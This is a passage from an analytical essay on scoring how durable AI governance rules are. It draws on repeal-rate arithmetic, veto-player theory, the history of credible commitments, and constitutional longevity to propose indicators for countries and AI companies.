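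|---|---|---|
| Level score now | 80 | 60 |
| Yearly chance of repeal | 25% | 3% |
| Durability score | 24 | 86 |
| Expected level after one year | 60 | 58 |
| Expected level after five years | 19 | 52 |

If r is the yearly chance of repeal, the formula is

expected level after t years = level now × (1 − r)^t

This gives 80 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 19 for A and 60 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 52 for B. B overtakes A after ln(80/60) / ln(0.97/0.75) ≈ 1.1 years. The five-year figures are averages over possible futures. If a repeal leaves nothing behind, A's actual level in five years will be either 80 or 0, and 0 is about three times as likely.

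The repeal rates are the weakest part of the calculation, so a publisher should show what happens if they are wrong.

| A's yearly rate | B's yearly rate | A after five years | B after five years | B overtakes A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 19 | 52 | 1.1 years |
| 25% | 10% | 19 | 35 | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 3% | 47 | 52 | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 5% | 47 | 46 | 5.3 years |
| 5% | 3% | 62 | 52 | 13.8 years |
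| 10% | 10% | 47 | 35 | Never |

If B's rate is 3%, B will be ahead after five years as long as A's rate is above about 8.4%, a third of the original estimate. The date when B overtakes A is much more sensitive to errors in these rates.

The comparison also depends on what follows a repeal, since a weaker rule may replace the repealed one, as in Colorado. If both arrangements fell back to a level of 40 instead of 0, their expected levels after five years would be 49 for A and 57 for B, and B would overtake A after 2.7 years.

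The formula also spreads the risk evenly over time, although an executive order is in most danger when a new president takes office. A yearly risk of 25% compounds to 68% over four years. If all of that risk falls on an inauguration four years away, A stays at 80 until then and drops to an expected 25, compared with 53 for B. Someone worried about a danger in the next two years should prefer A. The publisher should therefore print the date of the next scheduled change of leader beside the durability score.

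### Who has to agree to a change

Research on political institutions suggests how to estimate durability. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart.

Counting formal approvals can overstate the number of veto players. Tsebelis starts with the bodies named in the constitution, replaces a parliament with the parties in its stable majority, and then removes any player whose views lie within the range of the others'. If one disciplined party held the US presidency and both chambers of Congress, the three would count as a single veto player. Similarly, a company board that always shares the chief executive's view adds no protection, even if the safety framework requires its approval.

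Henisz (2015), in *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, turns this idea into a yearly index of political constraints from 0 to 1. The model places all possible policies on a line and measures how much of the line every veto player would prefer to the current policy. A ruler who can act alone scores 0. With one independent legislative chamber, the ruler's preference, the chamber's preference and the current policy can fall in six orders. In two of them, the current policy lies between the two preferences, so the ruler and the chamber can't agree on any change and the constraint is 1. In the other four, they agree on half the line and the constraint is ½. Averaging the six gives a score of ⅔, and a second independent chamber raises it to ⅘.

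Henisz then adjusts for party control. Let f be the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. For a country with two chambers that have the same f, the score is

0.8 × f if the executive's party controls both chambers

0.8 × (1 − f) if its opponents control both

Suppose one party has a large majority and f is 0.25. The score is 0.2 if that party also holds the executive and 0.6 if it doesn't. One election can therefore triple the score without any change to the constitution, much as elections moved Polity's scores. But if two parties have equal numbers of seats, f is about 0.5 and both formulas give 0.4. The index then doesn't distinguish a legislature that supports the executive from one that opposes it, a difference that mattered so much in the United States in 2025.

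A durability score could average the results of several past elections instead of using only the latest one. It should also count veto players for each rule rather than for the whole country, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

The history of US legislation fits the theory. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* summarises a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were more likely after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically.

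### What makes a promise credible

England's Stuart kings often broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £96,000 for a year at 10% and then refused to repay the principal, which remained unpaid until 1628. After the revolution of 1688 removed James II, lenders became far more willing to lend to the government. North and Weingast report in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

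North and Weingast attribute this to new limits on the Crown:

- The king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan.
- He could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him.
- Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan.
- Loans went through the new Bank of England, so a government that defaulted would have had trouble drawing on its current loan.
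- Opponents had already dethroned two kings, which made the threat of removal believable.

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they seem. In a later paper with the same main title, *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium on British debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and even rose. They also find that interest rates fluctuated with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century.

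Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that the British government's credibility as a borrower depended on which party controlled Parliament and the ministries. Many of its creditors belonged to the coalition around the Whig party, which voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. He concludes that having several veto points is neither necessary nor sufficient for a credible promise. One French proposal of 1715 would have limited the monarchy to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

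An AI governance index should record what the people who can veto a rule's repeal would lose if the rule were repealed. A safety committee whose members earn more with every product release is a weak safeguard, no matter how many approvals the rules require.

Stasavage also notes that when tax revenue falls short, any veto player can cause a default by blocking the measures needed to pay the debt. Most AI laws stay in force unless someone repeals them, so additional veto players protect them. But additional veto players endanger a testing institute that needs new money every year, because any body that must approve its budget can close it by doing nothing.

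### Six questions for countries and companies

These findings suggest six questions that a publisher could ask about each arrangement.

| Question | Country | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What is its legal form? | Statute, decree or informal agreement | Charter, contract or published policy |
| Who can amend it alone? | A president, a minister, or nobody | The chief executive, the board, or nobody |
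| How much notice must they give? | Time between proposal and vote, and whether an election comes in between | Whether the company must announce a change before it takes effect |
| Where does its funding come from? | Fees or a multi-year budget, or a yearly vote | A protected budget for staff and computing, or whatever management allows |
| Who outside can enforce it? | Independent courts, and people with a right to sue | Regulators, attorneys general, or customers with a contract |
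| Has it survived a change of leader or incentives? | A government of another party kept it | A new chief executive kept it, or the company kept it at a high cost |

The UK AI Security Institute would do badly on the first two questions because it has no statutory basis, but well on the last because it survived a change of government. California's SB 53 would do well on the first two because it is a statute, but badly on the last because the state has not yet had a new governor since it passed.

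Anthropic's safety framework would score poorly on notice, because under California's 30-day rule outsiders may learn of a withdrawn promise too late to object.

The last question should get more weight than the others because its answer records what has happened rather than what should happen. For example, voluntary testing in the United States has outlasted Colorado's statute. One explanation for such cases, from *Persistent Unilateral Action*, is that a president's order can last if it strengthens interest groups that then defend it.

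### Estimating repeal rates from few repeals

A publisher could give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, but a total such as 7 out of 12 would not be the probability that an arrangement lasts. Estimating that probability requires data on how often similar arrangements have ended, and there is very little such data for AI rules. To be 95% confident that the yearly repeal rate is no higher than 3%, a publisher would need about 100 combined years in force without a repeal. Fifty laws with two years each would be enough, but only if repeals were independent of one another.

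A score could instead start from older kinds of rule. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected the constitutions of independent states since 1789 for *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. *How long do policy changes matter?* summarises a study of more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums.

| Arrangement | Survival | Implied yearly rate of loss |
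|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | Half last 18 years | About 4% |
| Narrowly approved state policies | Almost 80% are in place after 100 years | About 0.2% |

The referendum study compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. Just under 40% of the failed policies were also in place a century later, so half of the approved policies' apparent success would probably have happened anyway. The study found no sign that adopting a policy increases support for it. Instead, people seem to lose interest after the vote, and policies that attract more attention later are less likely to last. AI is likely to keep attracting attention, so 0.2% is a poor starting point for AI laws.

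Whether an executive order lasts also depends a lot on the next president. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's executive orders in his first year, while Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's.

Once a publisher has chosen a comparison group, it can combine that history with new evidence:

rate = (earlier repeals + new repeals) / (earlier years in force + new years in force)

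Suppose the publisher counts the comparison group as one repeal in 20 years, or 5% a year. If AI rules of the same type then have two repeals in ten years, the estimate becomes 3/30, or 10% a year. The weight given to the comparison group is a judgment, so the publisher should state it and show the estimate under other weights.

Even a good average rate hides variation with age. About 7% of constitutions last less than two years, and Elkins and colleagues find that the risk of a constitution ending peaks at around 10 and 35 years. Polity's count of years since the last regime change would therefore be a poor durability score by itself.

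For the next few years, a publisher would be more honest giving broad ranges than exact percentages. It might say that an arrangement has a 20% to 60% chance of lasting five years. An advantage of durability scores over level scores is that later events can prove them wrong. About four in five arrangements with a score near 80 should still be in force five years later. If only half are, the publisher should revise its method.

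### Comparing one year with the next

A publisher should keep a small, fixed core of indicators, as Morck and Shou proposed for Doing Business. For AI, the core could include whether a law is in force on a given date and who can stop the release of a model. When the core becomes outdated, the publisher can issue the old and new versions together for several editions.

Whenever the method changes, the publisher should recalculate all past scores, as the World Bank did in 2025. The publisher can then explain each change in the published score, such as a hypothetical country's fall from 62 to 51.

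| Step | Score | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score published last year | 62 | | |
| Same year, after correcting a misread law | 60 | −2 | Error |
| Same year, with the new method | 57 | −3 | Method |
| This year, with the new method | 51 | −6 | Event |

Only six of the 11 points reflect something that happened in the country. For each event, the publisher should name the decision, its date, and who could reverse it. A reader would then know whether the six points came from one minister's order or from a vote in parliament.

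Both scores also need intervals. *Developing and evaluating governance indexes* doubts that confidence intervals are best practice for every index. A narrow interval can make readers too confident if it covers only one kind of uncertainty, as the rank intervals in the Global Index on Responsible AI do. The case for intervals is stronger for durability scores, because one more repeal can double the estimated repeal rate.

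### When one weak area should cap the total

An average is suitable when a strength in one area can really make up for a weakness in another. A country with several good channels for reporting AI incidents may not need another. But detailed rules cannot make up for the absence of anyone who can enforce them. In such cases the publisher can cap the total:

total = the smaller of (the weighted average) and (the score for the critical area + 20)

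With this cap, Arden, the invented country whose average stayed at 62 when its court score fell to 6, would score 26 in total. The margin of 20 is arbitrary, so the publisher should test other values and also publish the uncapped average. A cap is easier to understand than a geometric mean because readers can see which area limited the score.

For AI companies, the clearest candidate for scoring is the power to stop a release, because even precise thresholds like xAI's constrain nobody if crossing them has no consequences.

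A cap also magnifies errors. With three equally weighted areas, a 10-point mistake in one area moves the average by about three points, but the same mistake in the critical area moves a capped total by 10. Missing evidence, such as a company's silence about how it protects model weights, should therefore not trigger a cap. The publisher should instead show the range of possible totals.

The durability score needs more caution. Capping it whenever one person can end an arrangement would have given a misleadingly low score to the US testing agreements, which lasted anyway.

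### Rules that last but do harm

A durable rule can be a bad one. Tsebelis points out that whether people should want stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo. A law that lets a security agency use AI to track a government's critics would do very well on the six questions if it had its own budget, loyal judges to enforce it and a record of surviving elections.

This is another reason to keep the two scores separate and never reward durability for its own sake. If the level score starts at zero, a useless rule and a harmful one both score zero. Publishers could list harmful arrangements separately, with their own durability scores, so readers can see which abuses are likely to outlast the current government.

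Weak rules can also do damage. If Congress passed a mild AI law that overrode stricter state laws, its durability would be a drawback for anyone who preferred the state laws. The expected level of the federal law would not show this, so the publisher would have to compare it with what the states would otherwise have kept.

### Lasting procedures and revisable content

The strongest objection to rewarding permanence in AI governance is that the technology changes fast. A test for dangerous capabilities may be useless two years later, and a threshold based on computing power may miss a more efficient model. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the general problem that countries with more veto players are better at sustaining policies but worse at adapting them. Tsebelis adds that when a political system can't produce change, judges or officials may make the rules themselves, or the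 whole government may fall.

Evidence from constitutions suggests that adaptable arrangements can last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Their explanation is that an ambitious leader is less likely to replace a constitution that is easy to amend. They also expect flexibility to matter more when technology or other conditions change quickly.

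In their later book chapter *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) describe the US Constitution as an outlier that has survived without much of the flexibility they recommend.

A document may also survive without imposing the same limits. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used constitutional amendments to relax their own term limits. Similarly, Anthropic's safety framework still exists, but without the unconditional promise to pause. A durability score must therefore track the constraint rather than the document that contains it.

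Norway shows how the procedure for amending a constitution can last while the constitution's content changes. The document dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count 316 amendments in 67 different years. Some extended the vote from property holders and officials to all adults, and helped turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary democracy. But no single parliament can amend the constitution, because one parliament must receive the proposal and two thirds of the members of the next elected parliament must approve it. An amendment may not contradict the constitution's basic principles.

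AI legislation could divide its provisions in a similar way.

| Part of the arrangement | Examples | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting procedure | Testing before release, an outside body that can stop a release, published reasons for decisions | A new vote after an election, or a large majority |
| Revisable content | Computing thresholds, lists of tests, technical standards | A regulator's decision, after notice and with published evidence |

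A regulator could still get around this division by leaving the duty to test in place but raising the threshold until the duty covered no models, which would amount to a repeal. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the regulator tighten thresholds quickly but requiring a longer process to loosen them. However, some outdated restrictions would then stay in force longer than they should.

Brenner and Fazekas note in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* that European countries frequently modify laws shortly after enacting them. The durability score should not count every modification as a failure, because that would make well-maintained rules look fragile. A publisher could instead ask whether the revised rule still constrains the same people and addresses the same danger. Replacing an obsolete test with a better one would pass. The EU's delay of its high-risk duties would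 pass only in part, because the delay may exempt some products permanently.
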